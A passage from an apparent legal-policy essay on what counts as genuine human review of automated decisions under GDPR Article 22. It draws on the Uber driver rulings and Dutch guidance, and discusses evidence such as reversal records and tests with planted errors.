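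Courts have not treated a person's approval as enough by itself to count as human involvement. Uber's procedure required two people to agree on each decision about a driver, but the appeal court still treated three of the decisions as solely automated. A company therefore doesn't meet the rule by having staff approve decisions without reviewing them. The Dutch guidance makes human involvement harder to fake by requiring reviewers to consider factors the software didn't.

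The reply works only if judges and inspectors can tell a real review from a staged one. An employer could hold a scripted five-minute interview after deciding the result, and the Amsterdam ruling might accept it. Better evidence would be a list of cases in which a review changed the outcome, or results from tests of whether reviewers catch planted mistakes. A quota of reversals would be worse evidence because reviewers would overturn good decisions to meet it.

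Real review also takes time, so it matters that Article 22 covers only decisions with serious effects on a person. Nobody could investigate 400 payments a week without redoing the agents' work. But if the agents drop a dozen self-employed suppliers a year, the manager has time to phone each of them.
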